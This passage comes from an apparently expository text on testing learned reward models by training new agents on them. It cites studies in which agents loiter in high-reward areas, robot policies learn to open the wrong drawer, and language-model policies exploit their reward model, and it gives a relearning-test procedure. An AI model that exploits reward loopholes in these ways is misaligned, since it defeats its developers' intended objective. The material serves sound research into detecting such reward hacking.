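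Another of their rewards, a weighted sum of features, produced the most realistic routes when they planned directly from it. But a new agent trained on it reached the goal in at most 38.5% of episodes, and the rate fell to 17.5% as the agent learned to loiter in high-reward areas. A third reward predicted the ships' moves better than the others, but its retraining results varied widely across the three seeds. Route planning, move prediction and retraining therefore need separate tests.

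An agent's true score can rise while another part of its behavior gets worse. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, fine-tuned robot policies on frozen reward models that score camera images. This is milder than a relearning test because the policies had already learned the task to some extent. When the task was to open the middle drawer, training on a reward model called Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the true outcome raised success by 13.9 points and wrong openings by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error.

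The reward model had looked accurate beforehand, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, mainly because most failures were obvious. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, little better than chance. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains agents on its learned rewards in two sets of tasks, but in two harder tasks it checks only whether the reward separates good behavior from bad. The drawer results suggest that such a check can miss serious errors.

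Some studies also change how the environment responds to actions, so the new agent may reach states that neither earlier agent visited. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) added wind to a lunar lander and found that a reward learned without wind still trained mostly good policies, with some failures. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates each learned reward on 1,000 randomly generated sets of dynamics. A developer needs this harder test only if the new agent will work under different conditions.

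*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) built a similar step into language model training. The study refitted the reward model over four rounds, using a larger reward model in place of people. Restarting the policy from the same base model in each round was robust, but policies carried over from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early exploitation of the reward. Fitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked best. The base model had already learned from example answers, so restarting from it is easier than learning from scratch.

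### A procedure for the relearning test

The outcome depends on how the relearner trains as well as on the reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the choice of algorithm, network, computing power and other settings may all affect such evaluations. A control group trained on the true reward separates the two. These settings are a starting point for a value-based agent on a small or medium-sized task:

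1. Run reward learning ten times with different seeds. Freeze each reward model, including its normalization, and keep the sampler.
2. Train five relearners on each frozen model with the sampler's algorithm and settings. Start each one with new networks and an empty replay buffer.
3. Train at least ten control agents in the same way on the true reward.
4. For epsilon-greedy relearners, lower ε from 1 to 0.05 over the first half of training. For softmax relearners, set the temperature from the measured action gaps and add an exploration floor. In both groups, make one episode in ten fully random.
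5. Train for as many steps as the sampler had, then continue to four times that number. At regular intervals, score the greedy policy on both the true reward and the learned one.
6. Count specific failures, such as parcels delivered to the wrong address, as well as the average return.

If the environment is small enough to store the values of its states and actions in a table, the developer should also calculate the best policy for the frozen reward directly, as McKinney and colleagues did. This finds every loophole worth exploiting, including those the relearners missed.

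Extra relearners can't replace extra reward-learning runs. Suppose results have a standard deviation of 1 between reward models and 1 between relearners trained on the same model. Ten models with five relearners each give a standard error of 0.35 for the average. Training all fifty relearners on one model raises it to 1.01, because they share that model's errors. If one in five reward models is faulty, ten reward-learning runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one faulty model, compared with 49% for three runs. A developer who wants to approve one particular reward model, rather than the method that produced it, should train all the relearners on that model.

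The combination of scores points to the cause:

| Sampler | Relearners on the learned reward | Control agents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good throughout | Good | The reward can train new agents under the tested conditions |
| Good | Poor, but they collect more learned reward than the sampler | Good | The reward model has a loophole |
| Good | Poor, and they collect less learned reward than the sampler | Good | The reward favors good behavior but gives too little guidance towards it, or the relearners explore too little |
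| Good | Good at first, then worse | Good throughout | The relearners find a loophole late |
| Poor | Good | Good | The sampler failed to learn, but the reward is usable |
| Any | Poor | Poor | The relearners' settings are at fault, so the test is inconclusive |

The second and third rows call for different remedies. After finding a loophole, developers can have people compare clips of the relearner with clips of the sampler, add these comparisons to the old ones, refit the reward model and repeat the test with a new relearner. An ensemble of reward models may also help. If the problem is a lack of guidance, the reward model needs more comparisons of early and mediocre behavior, which developers can take from the sampler's first rounds or the relearner's attempts.

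When nobody can write down the true reward, people have to judge the new agent's behavior. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that human approval also trained the reward model, so this test can repeat the mistakes made in training. The overlap is smaller when the judges made none of the original comparisons and watch whole episodes instead of short clips. Measuring an outcome that played no part in the comparisons, such as how many customers received the right parcel, also reduces it.
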